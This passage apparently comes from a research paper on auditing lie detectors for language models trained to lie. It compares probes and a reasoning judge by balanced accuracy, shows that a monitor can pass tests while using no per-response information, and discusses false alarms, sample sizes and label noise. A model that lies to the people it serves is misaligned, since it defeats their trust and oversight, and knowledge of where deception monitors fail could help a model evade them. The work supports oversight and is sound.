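where γ is the earlier measure of a probe's quality, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. For the detectors that Cooney and colleagues tried on models trained to lie, this gives:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Advantage if half are lies | Advantage if 1% are lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.0008 |
| Probe with a follow-up question | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.006 |
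| Judge that reads the reasoning | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.013 |

The last column assumes that the detectors' error rates stay the same when lies become rare. In that case, the monitor passes all three tests at ε = 0.05 although it uses no information about any particular response. False alarms also become a serious problem. If the probe with the follow-up question correctly classifies 65% of lies and 65% of honest answers, it flags 3,530 of 10,000 responses, and only 65 of those are lies.

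A real measurement would use a monitor that already gives different responses different probabilities, and the advantage would show what the activations add to that monitor. The auditor would fix a list of tests in advance and label a random sample of responses from actual use. For a thousand tests that return 1 only on lies, with ε = 0.001 and lies making up 1% of responses, the earlier formula for rare events implies that the auditor would need about 69,000 labelled responses, up to a constant factor.

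The labels may be harder to get right than the sample size. When Hopkins and colleagues had a stronger model review their labels, about a quarter of them changed. If 1% of responses are lies and reviewers wrongly label 1% of honest responses as lies, about half of the recorded lies will be mistakes.
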